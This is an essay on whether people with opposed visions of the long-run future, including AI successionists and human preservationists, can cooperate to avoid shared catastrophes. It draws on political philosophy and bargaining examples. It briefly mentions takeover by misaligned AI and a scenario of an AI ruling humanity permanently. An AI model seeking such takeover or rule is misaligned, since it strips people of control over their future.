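# Cooperation between people who want different long-run futures

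## The claim that agreeing on what to avoid is enough

People who think about humanity's long-run future disagree about what it should look like, but they seem to agree much more about what to avoid. Hardly anyone wants human extinction or a future filled with suffering. Many people who work on catastrophic risk therefore think that rivals can cooperate now to prevent the disasters they all fear, and argue about the ideal future later. Whether this follows is a question for moral philosophy and game theory as much as for politics. The question has become pressing because of artificial intelligence (AI), where people with opposed hopes have recently signed the same warnings.

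In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Kurzweil looks forward to the Singularity, a point after which machines far more capable than people remake the world. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him predicting about 20,000 years' worth of progress within this century, and lives that last "as long as we want". McKibben wrote *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age*. The Intercept's *Bill McKibben on How Climate Crises and New Technologies Will Change What...* (2019) opens with a warning that people have "taken for granted the stability of the human species". The future Kurzweil hopes for is close to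 the one McKibben fears. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, while competing to build the technology.

A later appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), drew an even more unlikely mix of signers. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports building it. The signers included Prince Harry, Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak (O'Brien, 2025). Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did a papal adviser on AI and several evangelical leaders.

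The signatories' comments collected in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) suggest different views on whether superintelligence should ever be built. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, writes about the research needed to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls creating such machines "immoral" and "completely unnecessary". If scientists one day showed that superintelligence was safe and the public came to support it, Bengio's objection would lapse, but Moore's might well remain.

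The claim that agreeing on what to avoid is enough assumes that people agree more about what to avoid than what to seek, and that this agreement can support cooperation. A commenter in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, asserts the first point about most human values. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, supported the second by arguing that the world has cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI calls for the same effort. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, two signatories of that statement give a reason for setting ideals aside. They regard avoiding existential risk from superintelligence and slowing and reversing global warming as the two preconditions of "any positive future".

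The argument so far is incomplete, because two parties can fear the same outcome and still do nothing about it, or fight over how to prevent it. Some terms from the study of catastrophic risk and from bargaining theory help explain what else the claim requires.

### The terms

A stakeholder is a person, group, company or state that can affect the long-run future or has an interest in it. If a village is arguing over its last open field, the stakeholders include the farmer who owns it and the child who will grow up next to whatever replaces it. A vision of the long-run future is a view of what the world should ultimately be like, over centuries or longer. One villager might want the field to be an oak wood in two hundred years, while another wants a town there.

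An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes such a catastrophe as a near-total loss of value, and gives extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers) as examples. The definition based on "potential" is not fully neutral, because what counts as humanity's potential depends on what one hopes humanity will become.

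An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. People who worry about s-risks fear that civilisation will survive, spread, and contain more misery than any past century, much as a patient may fear decades of untreatable pain more than death. MacAskill therefore treats s-risks as affecting how good the future is if humanity survives, separate from the chance that it survives.

A shared flat illustrates the bargaining terms. Two flatmates each cook and clean for themselves, but one hates cooking and the other hates cleaning. If each takes over the chore the other hates, both gain. This swap is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, compared with a stated baseline. Here the baseline is their present routine. Compared with last year, when they could afford a cleaner, the same swap might leave one of them worse off.

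Let u(x) be the value of outcome x by a party's own standards. Then x is a Pareto improvement on baseline b if u(x) ≥ u(b) for every party and u(x) > u(b) for at least one. This is a stricter test than asking whether total value goes up. *Meet the Players*, a book chapter that treats civilisation as a game among people with different values, gives the example of Alice telling Bob that she will gain more than he will lose. Even if she is right, Bob has good reason to fight her. The Pareto test also doesn't require measuring Alice's gains and Bob's losses on a common scale. Adding them up does, and that becomes harder as minds grow less alike.

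Once the flatmates have made every swap that helps one and hurts neither, they are on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. One flatmate may do most of the housework at one point on the frontier and very little at another, so reaching it does not settle who gets what. That usually depends partly on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no deal. If the talks fail, each flatmate goes back to doing both chores. The one who can afford to eat out every night loses less from this, so can hold out for better terms.

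Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, which over a few generations changed where ordinary families lived and what they did all day. Writers also speak of a "post-AGI" world, meaning the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work that people do. In most of what follows, the two terms refer to roughly the same situation.

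### How far the visions differ

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, is the fullest recent catalogue of hopes for the world after AGI. It sorts them into five rough clusters, each of which depends on assumptions that could be false.

| Cluster | The future it describes | An assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | AI makes resources so plentiful, and bargaining so cheap, that cooperation pays better than conflict | People care more about how much they have than about having more than others |
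| Liberal pluralism | Communities pursue their own ideals, and anyone may leave | Some institution can protect the right to leave, even against very powerful AI |
| Waypoint futures | Humanity keeps its options open and reflects before it commits itself | Institutions can keep options open without becoming permanent themselves |
| Cosmic bargains | Humans accept a limited share of the universe from their AI successors, in return for survival | Humans have some leverage, or the AI systems have reasons of their own to make a deal |
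| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want on reflection, and helps to bring it about | AI can do this without distorting what people want |

The engineer Eric Drexler is one source of the abundance argument. The waypoint cluster includes what MacAskill calls viatopia, an intermediate state of society from which a very good future can be reached, whatever that turns out to be. The clusters overlap, and the survey presents them as ideas that can be combined. For example, a liberal pluralist can welcome abundance. But some pairs conflict. Liberal pluralists deny that anyone has the authority to decide values for others, and the centralised version of preference extrapolation gives an AI something very like that authority. A cosmic bargain divides up the future once, whereas pluralists want people to be able to move between communities indefinitely.

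Views outside the five clusters widen the range. The philosopher David Pearce wants to re-engineer the biology of pain so that future minds are motivated by gradients of bliss. Others would use technology to make people healthier and longer-lived but stop short of anything that dissolves human identity, and some hope that humans and machines will merge. The survey understates this variety because it draws almost entirely on AI safety, effective altruism and analytic philosophy, and includes almost nothing from religious or non-Western thought.

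Some of the disagreement may be shallower than it appears. The survey suggests that people who fear the misuse of AI tend to tolerate concentrated power, while people who fear permanent rule by one faction want power spread out. They disagree partly about which danger is greater, which is a factual question, and evidence could narrow that disagreement. The leaders of AI companies also describe a future that nearly everyone would like, with cured diseases and cheap energy, but Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* calls such lists of benefits "a far cry from" a complete vision. The lists leave open who would govern, for example.

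### Four stakeholders

Four invented stakeholders can stand for the range. They are purer than real people, who mostly hold mixtures.

The happiness maximiser wants the future to contain as much happiness as possible. Suffering counts as a loss, but enough happiness elsewhere can make up for it. This stakeholder always wants more, because a second galaxy full of happy lives is worth as much to them as the first.

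The suffering-focused stakeholder prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. Giving suffering some extra weight is common. MacAskill weights bads roughly four to ten times as heavily as goods, even though he thinks that work on improving good futures probably matters more than work on s-risks. The suffering-focused stakeholder goes further, and may doubt that any amount of bliss could compensate for extreme agony.

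The human preservationist wants recognisably human life to continue, with people still making the decisions that matter. McKibben holds a similar view, as does the coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which the Future of Life Institute publishes. The coalition demands that AI serve humanity, not the reverse.

Successionists think humanity would do well to create flourishing artificial minds and then cede the future to them, much as parents make way for children. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* gives the roboticist Hans Moravec and some of the economist Robin Hanson's writing as examples. It leaves the view out of its main list because people dispute whether it is a positive vision.

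### The five premises

With these stakeholders in mind, one can write out the claim that agreement on what to avoid is enough for cooperation as five premises:

1. Shared worst outcomes: the stakeholders rank the same outcomes as worst.
2. A shared fear that is reason enough to act: their common fear of those outcomes gives each of them enough reason to help prevent them.
3. A deal better for all: some joint arrangement is better for each stakeholder than no deal.
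4. The ability to choose and keep a deal: they can settle on one such arrangement and stick to it.
5. A choice of ideal that can wait: they can prevent the worst outcomes without first deciding, or accidentally deciding, between their ideals.

The signatures on the AI statements are most relevant to whether people agree on the worst outcomes, but they don't settle even that, because people can use the same word for different fears. If thriving AI systems replaced humanity, the preservationist would have lost everything, while the successionist might be delighted. The suffering-focused stakeholder may think extinction less bad than survival with vast suffering.

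People can also sincerely fear an outcome but not strongly enough to act, since prevention is burdensome and each party would rather leave it to someone else. In July 2026, staff from competing AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of them "don't want a pause". They may have good reasons, but their alarm did not commit them to a pause, the most obvious remedy.

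The premise that some deal is better for everyone fails if one stakeholder expects to do at least as well without a deal as with any on offer. A company that believes it will win the race to transformative AI expects this, rightly or wrongly. Stakeholders with unlimited appetites, like the happiness maximiser, add to the problem because they will trade while there are spare resources, but may eventually want the resources that other people are living on.

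When several deals would benefit everyone, the parties may quarrel over which to adopt, or adopt one and then break it. *Meet the Players* gives an example of each. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often refuse a very unequal split, even though a small share is better than nothing. In the second example, a buyer who pays a stranger in advance may never receive the goods, so a sensible buyer keeps the money and a trade that would have helped both never happens. The policy writer Dean Ball has raised a version of the first worry about the superintelligence statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi reports Ball's objection that any worked-out form of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

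The last premise could fail because the measures that prevent a catastrophe may also determine what kind of future follows. A world body strong enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI, for instance, might also be strong enough to decide who settles space, and on what terms. How much this matters depends on how much value is at stake in the choice between ideals. As an illustration, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding near-term catastrophe, and that the future, if it does, will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing the whole risk of catastrophe would then add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%). On numbers like these, most of the value depends on the choice between ideals, which the four stakeholders propose to leave for later. The inputs are rough, though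 MacAskill says they are close to his own views, and the stakeholders would not agree on what the best feasible future is.

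## Agreement about evils without agreement about ideals

The premise that stakeholders rank the same outcomes as worst draws on an older idea in political philosophy, that people can agree about evils while disagreeing about ideals. The best-known defence of this idea is in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), by the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper. He contrasted utopian engineers, who draw up a blueprint of the ideal society and work towards it, with piecemeal engineers, who try to find and remove the worst evils around them. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 essay, quotes his warning that the utopian method "demands a strong centralized rule of a few".

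Popper argued in *Utopia and Violence* that people can agree on evils more easily than on ideals. Poverty, unemployment, war and disease exist now, and the people who suffer from them can describe them to others. Ideals come from the dreams of poets and prophets, and "cannot be discussed, only proclaimed from the housetops". Since no science can choose between ultimate ends, rival utopians have no reliable way to settle their disagreement, and each must win the others over or crush them. A utopian plan also takes so long to carry out that people may change their minds before it is finished, and the planners then have to suppress them too.

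Popper thought that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals, and that governments should fight misery and leave happiness to private effort. Cooperation needs only the first claim, so a happiness maximiser can cooperate while rejecting the second. The first claim is only comparative, because Popper admitted that some people love violence and that no argument can force them to stop. His reason for it also covers only evils that somebody is already suffering. Nobody has lived through human extinction, so people who share a fear of it must have other reasons.

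### Putting cruelty first

The political theorist Judith Shklar went further and built a theory of politics on a single greatest evil, without proposing a greatest good. Her essay "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) starts from a *summum malum*, or greatest evil, "which all of us know and would avoid if only we could" (quoted in Kaufmann, *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*). She meant cruelty and the fear it inspires. Shklar worried most about governments, because they have police and prisons, so she wanted laws and institutions that limit what officials can do to people.

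In an earlier essay, *Putting Cruelty First*, Shklar (1982) suggests that not everyone ranks cruelty as the worst vice. She defines cruelty as deliberately inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear. She recalls a devout Catholic friend who asked her why liberals bring everything down to cruelty. He hated cruelty too, but Christians see sin as an offence against God, and they consider pride the worst sin because it rejects God. Shklar concludes that most people may agree about right and wrong and still differ enormously in how they rank the vices.

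The premise of shared worst outcomes is a claim about how people rank evils, so it faces a serious difficulty if people can agree that something is evil but rank it differently. Popper mentions the religious persecutors who burned people alive with the kind intention of saving souls from hell. Such a persecutor might agree that burning someone is terrible but think damnation far worse. Similarly, two people who both call torture evil can disagree about whether to prevent it when doing so means giving up something that one of them ranks higher.

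In *On Negative Politics*, a reply to Shklar, Walzer doubts that anyone can build a politics on avoiding evils alone. If people wanted only to stay alive, their safest course might sometimes be to surrender to the tyrant or hide. They resist because they want to protect a way of life, including their families, property and religion, and people's ways of life differ. Walzer still thinks that very different societies should help defend one another against a violent common threat. A liberal should support even a society where landlords rule peasants if terrorists are trying to seize it. But a common enemy can hide how little allies share. Walzer points out that many revolutions begin with people who only want to restrain a ruler, and end under the control of people with an illiberal programme.

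### Three ways to agree on a ban on torture

How long an agreement lasts depends on why each side accepts it. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed testing whether each side would keep supporting the agreement if its own view became dominant. A ban on torture can pass or fail this test, depending on why each side supports it.

Suppose two sides in a civil war hold prisoners and agree not to torture them. Each keeps its word because the other could retaliate. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, calls this kind of arrangement a modus vivendi and compares it to a treaty between hostile states. Good negotiators draft such a treaty so that neither state gains by breaking it, given the damage to its reputation. But if one side wins the civil war and frees its own people, it loses its main reason not to torture the prisoners it holds. Rawls gives the example of Catholics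 and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both held that a ruler had a duty to repress heresy, so they could accept toleration only as a truce, and whichever faith came to dominate would abandon it.

In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the rule for its own moral reasons. A Catholic may oppose torture because God made every person in his image. A follower of Immanuel Kant may oppose it because the torturer uses a person as a mere tool. A third citizen may have no complete moral theory and simply think that a decent state does not torture. If Catholics become a large majority, the ban survives because they still have the same reason to keep it. Rawls had in mind agreement on the basic principles of a whole political system, so a single rule is a simplification, but the same test applies: whether support would survive a shift in power.

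An agreement that passes this test may still not last. Rawls assumes that the parties keep their views unchanged, but a church can change its doctrine. He also doubts that every moral view can join. Utilitarians want to maximise total or average welfare, and Rawls sees no guarantee that this would never require suppressing some people's basic liberties. The happiness maximiser may support the ban because torture produces false confessions and spreads fear, then drop it if they conclude that allowing torture would produce more happiness. Rawls hopes that some utilitarians will defend firm rules as the best means to welfare in the long run. Those who do can support the ban more reliably, though still less reliably than someone who thinks torture is wrong whatever its results.

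The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a third arrangement, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle a case without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, three judges might rule that a court may not use a confession because the police kept the suspect awake for four days. They agree that such confessions are unreliable and don't discuss their deeper reasons. One may care most about human dignity and another about convicting the right person, but neither has to say so. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives the example of protecting endangered species, which some people support out of duty to nature, some to keep ecosystems stable, and some because an obscure plant may yield a medicine. Sunstein thinks it a virtue that judges, who must decide many cases quickly and go on working together, can agree without attacking each other's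 deepest commitments.

Whether the judges' ruling passes Rawls's test depends partly on which judges come to dominate the court. The ruling will probably stand if they are judges who care about dignity, but judges who care only about accuracy may reverse it if someone invents a reliable way to check forced confessions. The judges didn't have to reveal their theories, so nobody can predict from the ruling itself whether it will last. Agreements of this kind are easier to reach than an overlapping consensus, but the parties know less about what they can count on later.

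Rawls thought that people who first accept toleration as a modus vivendi, or truce, may come to value it for its own sake, as many Catholics and Protestants did over generations. If a deal between rivals depends on a balance of power, as arms control usually does, they would have to preserve that balance until their attitudes changed.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

In November 1947 the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain addressed a conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He argued that the delegates could agree on practical principles of action, even though they came from opposed schools of thought and hardly had a common language. He believed that his own justification of human rights was the only one solidly based on truth, but he was willing to work with people who believed the same of a quite different justification.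 A Christian and a rationalist could write a common list of rights while still disagreeing about the reasons for it. In 1949 he retold a story about champions of opposed ideologies who had agreed on such a list, on condition that nobody asked them why.

Maritain's cooperation is closer to an overlapping consensus than to the agreement among Sunstein's judges, since each party has a full theory and commits to the list because of that theory. The cooperation should therefore last, by Rawls's test. But Maritain assumed that the Christian and the rationalist already believed in what he called the democratic charter. He did not explain how to reach agreement with someone whose convictions oppose that charter.

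In December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose fifth article forbids torture. No state voted against it, though eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. UNESCO's plan had been roughly for philosophers to find common ground first and for diplomats to build on it. In 1947 it sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires on the philosophical basis of human rights to thinkers, politicians, theologians and institutions around the world. It received about sixty replies, and a committee of experts wrote a report for the UN commission that would draft the declaration.

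According to the anthropologist Mark Goodale in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), most members of the commission apparently did not know that UNESCO was running a survey, and some were angry. They voted eight to four, with one abstention, not to pass the report to member states or use it in the drafting. The diplomats therefore produced their list without the philosophers' report, which fits Maritain's view that people can agree on practice without settling the theory. The episode is weaker evidence that such agreement changes what governments do, because the declaration was not legally binding and a government could vote for it without giving anything up.

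### When people agree only on the word

In his reply to the UNESCO survey, the British poet and art historian Herbert Read doubted that rights existed on a universal scale. He thought even the words could not pass from one country to another without ambiguity and misunderstanding.

The later history of torture supports him. The United States ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1994. In August 2002, lawyers at its Justice Department advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. Around the same time, the CIA began waterboarding prisoners, which makes them feel they are drowning. The government still said that it did not torture anyone, but it had narrowed its definition of torture. The department withdrew the opinion in 2004.

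Sunstein says people often agree on a general principle without agreeing on how it applies. They know that murder is wrong, for example, but disagree about abortion. American legislators have often created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and left other people to decide what those terms mean. But Rawls calls agreement on a conception of justice "worthless" unless people also agree on how to weigh evidence and apply the principles to particular situations. The same complaint could be made about the word "potential" in the definition of existential catastrophe.

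The objection is weaker than it seems, because nearly everyone counts the rack as torture, and even the lawyers of 2002 had to argue about borderline cases. One remedy is to agree on specific cases as well as on the word. The US Army's 2006 interrogation manual bans specific acts, including waterboarding, electric shocks and mock executions. A soldier can obey it without a theory of torture, and an official who wants to get round it has less room to argue. But people write such lists from experience, so a list may omit a new technique, and they have no past cases to draw on for an evil that has never happened.

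### Improving a society without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people who agree on which acts are evil can make sensible progress without knowing where they want to end up. Nobody needs to know that Everest is the highest mountain to find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. Similarly, the campaigners against slavery didn't need a theory of the perfectly just society, and didn't suppose that abolition would make society perfectly just.

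Sen added that knowing the ideal would not be enough either. Someone who likes red wine best and white second may dislike a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red than white is. Likewise, a society closer to the ideal can be worse than one further from it.

Sen's approach allows people to act together while their theories differ. Society x is better than society y on the shared ranking if every party ranks x above y, each for its own reasons. The suffering-focused stakeholder and the human preservationist may both prefer a world without torture to the same world with it. They can act on that preference even if they cannot agree whether a world of a few contented villages is better than a world of crowded cities. Sen accepts such gaps in the ranking as long as it covers some of the injustices that people can do something about.

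The political philosopher Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), explains how removing evils one at a time can lead people away from the best society. For example, five possible societies might be arranged in a row, with similar institutions next to each other, and score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 9 for justice. People living in the middle one, which scores 4, remove the nearest evil and reach 5, then remove another and reach 6. Each step improves their society but takes them further from the one that scores 9, which they could have reached only by going through the one that scores 3.

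Scores form this pattern when institutions depend on one another, so that a reform that helps in one setting does harm in another. For example, breaking up a monopoly usually benefits its customers, but if its factories pollute, competition may increase both output and smoke. Economists call this the problem of second best. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, accepts that it affects anyone who tries to improve society without an ideal.

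Gaus did not conclude that people should set out for the distant peak, because he thought that we can judge societies close to our own fairly well and distant ones badly. The 9 is therefore much less certain than the 5, and reformers who head for it give up a fairly sure improvement for one that may not exist, which is the tyranny in his title. Popper's point about changing aims makes the gamble worse, since people who have put up with the 3 may no longer want what lies beyond it. Berg looks for a middle course, in which people give up on a complete ideal and use Sunstein's method to make progress over time.

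These replies are good reasons to prefer nearby improvements when everyone shares one set of scores. The four stakeholders have different scores, so a step that removes an evil may take society towards one stakeholder's ideal and away from another's. For example, a permanent ban on building machines that can suffer would prevent one kind of cruelty, and the suffering-focused stakeholder and the human preservationist might both welcome it. The successionist may hate cruelty to machines as much as they do, but would have to oppose the ban because it would also rule out the flourishing artificial minds to whom the successionist hopes to leave the future.

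## Do people with different ideals fear the same outcomes?

People who disagree about a ban on machines that can suffer might still agree on which futures would be worst. Warnings about catastrophic risk usually mention extinction, and some add suffering on a vast scale. People with different ideals are more likely to share a fear of vast suffering than of extinction, although much depends on who is suffering.

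### Five futures, ranked by four stakeholders

The table ranks five futures by the standards of the four invented stakeholders, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with an equals sign for ties. The rankings are based on the assumptions that the vast happy civilisation contains almost no suffering and that many of the victims in the future of vast suffering are human. In the modest human future, a stable population lives roughly as people do now and never expands much. Replacement means that humans die out peacefully and conscious, flourishing AI systems inherit the future, whereas extinction leaves no successor.

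| Future | Happiness maximiser | Suffering-focused stakeholder | Human preservationist | Successionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast happy civilisation | 1= | 1= | 2 | 2 |
| Replacement by flourishing AI | 1= | 1= | 3= | 1 |
| Modest, stable human future | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Extinction | 4 | 1= | 3= | 4 |
| Vast suffering | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The happiness maximiser counts happiness equally wherever it occurs, so a galaxy of happy machines is as good as a galaxy of happy people. To the maximiser, the modest human future is only slightly better than extinction, because it contains so little happiness compared with what could have existed. If that future were permanent, the maximiser could call it an existential catastrophe, even though the human preservationist ranks it first.

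The strictest suffering-focused stakeholders rank a world where everyone is happy and a world where nobody exists equally at the top, because nobody suffers in either. This ranking leaves out the suffering that an extinction event would itself cause. The modest human future ranks lower because illness, grief and violence continue for as long as it lasts. Many people who give priority to suffering don't go this far. *Common ground for longtermists* (Baumann, 2020) points out that someone can put reducing suffering first and still value the preservation of humanity. That person would rank extinction lower.

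The preservationist ranks the vast happy civilisation second because people might change beyond recognition on the way to it, or leave the important decisions to machines. For the preservationist, extinction and replacement tie because neither leaves any humans. The successionist ranks replacement first and regards a permanently modest human future as a wasted opportunity, though better than extinction without successors.

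All four stakeholders rank vast suffering last, but their rankings of extinction range from joint first to fourth. So the premise that people with different ideals share the same worst outcomes holds among these stakeholders for vast suffering but not for extinction.

### "Humanity forever" or a "worthy successor"

Real people disagree about replacement as sharply as the preservationist and the successionist do. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, hopes that humanity will build a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition, an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value". Shapiro, who used to believe that humans were a stepping stone to machine life, takes Faggella to mean that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside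 (*AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, 2026).

The word "subsequently" in that definition implies that moral value follows from capability, but a very capable machine might feel nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* suggests that the permanent loss of consciousness from the universe might be a total loss, and that consciousness might accompany only a small subset of useful information processing. The cosmologist Martin Rees also sees humanity as a stepping stone, but the title of his interview with Faggella, The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes consciousness a condition for stepping aside. Anyone who accepts that condition should fear replacement by unconscious machines about as much as extinction. Successionists therefore have outcomes to fear too, and Faggella's conversation with the writer Robert Wright for the NonZero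 Newsletter (2026) covered succession scenarios to avoid.

Others seem less worried about what comes after humanity. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Richard Sutton, who compares AI systems to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off. He adds that he doesn't think "there's anything sacred about human DNA".

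The opposite position could be called "humanity forever". According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, the former congressman Brad Carson told a symposium organised by Faggella that AI could be "just a tool for us". An online essay, *why i am not a successionist*, concedes that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. Its objection to successors doesn't rely on any theory of value. It is based on a preference for one's own kind, like the preference people have for their own family over strangers with similar traits. Proof that AI systems were conscious and happy might satisfy Rees, but it wouldn't remove this objection.

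Some positions lie in between. In The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes that the successor should be a wiser civilisation, with AI as tools that help people think more clearly. Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label "successionist" hides a larger group of people who reject rule by alien machines but still want posthumans to displace the biological species, provided these posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. If this happened, a person who had planned to upload their mind to a computer might say humanity had survived, while a preservationist would probably say it had died out.

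Some people also accept an outcome like this only as the lesser evil. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her that this isn't his preferred outcome but that it is "still much better" than everyone dying. He is one anonymous person, though Teslo reports that the attitude is common in San Francisco. He and a preservationist could work together to stop an AI from killing everyone, but they would disagree if the safest way to do so were to put another AI in charge.

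### Survival and suffering in numbers

The happiness maximiser and the suffering-focused stakeholder disagree about extinction, but an example with assumed numbers shows that both can gain from the same package of measures. Suppose that a civilisation which survives turns out well with 95% probability and terribly with 5%. A good future is worth +100 to the maximiser and 0 to the suffering-focused stakeholder. A terrible one is worth −1,000 to both, and extinction is worth 0 to both. The value of certain survival is then:

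- for the maximiser, 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = +45
- for the suffering-focused stakeholder, 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = −50

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of these amounts, or +0.45 and −0.5. A project that only raises the chance of survival therefore helps one of them and harms the other.

Suppose a different project cuts the chance of the terrible outcome, given survival, from 5% to 4%. Certain survival would then be worth 96 − 40 = +56 to the maximiser, 11 more than before, and −40 to the suffering-focused stakeholder, 10 more than before. Both want this project, and both also want the two projects together, even though the other project is bad by the suffering-focused stakeholder's standards.

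| Change | Happiness maximiser | Suffering-focused stakeholder |
|---|---|---|
| One more percentage point of survival | +0.45 | −0.5 |
| Terrible outcome cut from 5% to 4%, given survival | +11 | +10 |
| Both changes, with survival rising from 80% to 81% | +9.36 | +7.6 |

The gains in the last row are smaller because the cut helps only if civilisation survives, which is no longer certain. The maximiser goes from 0.80 × 45 = 36 to 0.81 × 56 = 45.36, and the suffering-focused stakeholder goes from −40 to −32.4. The suffering-focused stakeholder would still break even if the package cut the chance of a terrible outcome only to about 4.94%.

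*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025) compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery where some of the prizes are s-risks. People who disagree about whether to buy more tickets can still agree to improve the tickets they already have.

The result depends on some of the assumptions. If the chance of a terrible future were above one in eleven, or about 9%, the maximiser would also count survival as bad on balance. Evidence about that chance could therefore lead the maximiser to agree with the suffering-focused stakeholder about extinction. It couldn't lead the suffering-focused stakeholder to favour survival, because that stakeholder gets nothing from a good future and loses from any chance of a terrible one. The example also assumes that someone knows how to make a terrible future less likely. Ajantaival admits that long-term effects are very hard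 to predict and that researchers have no clear consensus on what to aim for. Without a credible way to reduce s-risks, only the survival half of the package remains, and the stakeholders are opposed again.

### Common ground and its limits

Tobias Baumann's essay suggests some outcomes that people with different ideals have reason to fear. He writes for longtermists, who give special weight to the long-run future, and especially those in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Some of them mainly want to prevent extinction and others mainly want to prevent suffering. Baumann argues that both groups have reason to prevent large wars, which make extinction, civilisational collapse and s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) more likely. He thinks both should want people to examine powerful technologies before building them, and want careful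 moral reflection to guide the future instead of blind competition. Both should also fear a permanent worldwide dictatorship, especially under a malevolent leader.

He adds better values to the list, meaning impartial concern for all sentient beings, including future ones. Only his intended audience shares this goal, as he implies when he notes how uncommon these views are in wider society. A preservationist who prefers their own kind rejects impartiality. Avoiding a world war is a much safer basis for cooperation among all four stakeholders.

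Baumann limits his claim to improving the future if civilisation survives. In a footnote, he writes that many value systems share an interest in preventing extinction, but not necessarily all suffering-focused ones. He gives two reasons why people with suffering-focused views might support it anyway. Work against nuclear war or engineered diseases may make the world more stable, which they want for other reasons. And if humans died out, an alien civilisation with worse values might settle the space that humans would have settled. The first reason seems much stronger, because the second requires aliens to exist, to reach the same places and to be crueller than people.

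In *Why altruists should be cooperative*, Vinding (2020) suggests that everyone can agree the worst s-risks are worth avoiding, and that most people would give at least weak support to preventing intense suffering if it required very little of them. Those are modest claims, and such weak support might not achieve much. His stronger argument is that polarisation, hatred and revenge may be among the main causes of the s-risks in which someone inflicts suffering on purpose, so campaigners against suffering who make enemies risk increasing the danger they want to reduce. He also recognises good reasons to refuse cooperation, such as when the other side is aggressive or when one's own side has already conceded too much.

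Brian Tomasik, who also gives priority to reducing suffering, argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) for helping rival moral views when this requires little sacrifice. He imagines two clubs that promote competing text editors at a university fair. Each club thinks the other's editor is harmful and counts every member its rival gains as half a loss. An hour spent organising the fair brings each club 10 new members, so it is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to the club that spends it. An hour spent on a club's own stall brings that club 15 members and its rival none, so it is worth 15. But if both clubs therefore work on their own stalls, each ends up with 15 − 7.5 = 7.5, whereas if both help with the fair, each gains 20 members and ends up with 20 − 10 = 10.

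This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by being selfish whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both are selfish. Tomasik argues that cooperation is worthwhile more often than the single fair suggests, because groups meet again, reputations spread, and people who help others strengthen a norm that later protects them. People might also discover that the other side's values were right. Under his rule, people stop helping a group that keeps acting against their own values. He warns that governments' concessions are hard to verify, because a government may concede only what it would have done anyway.

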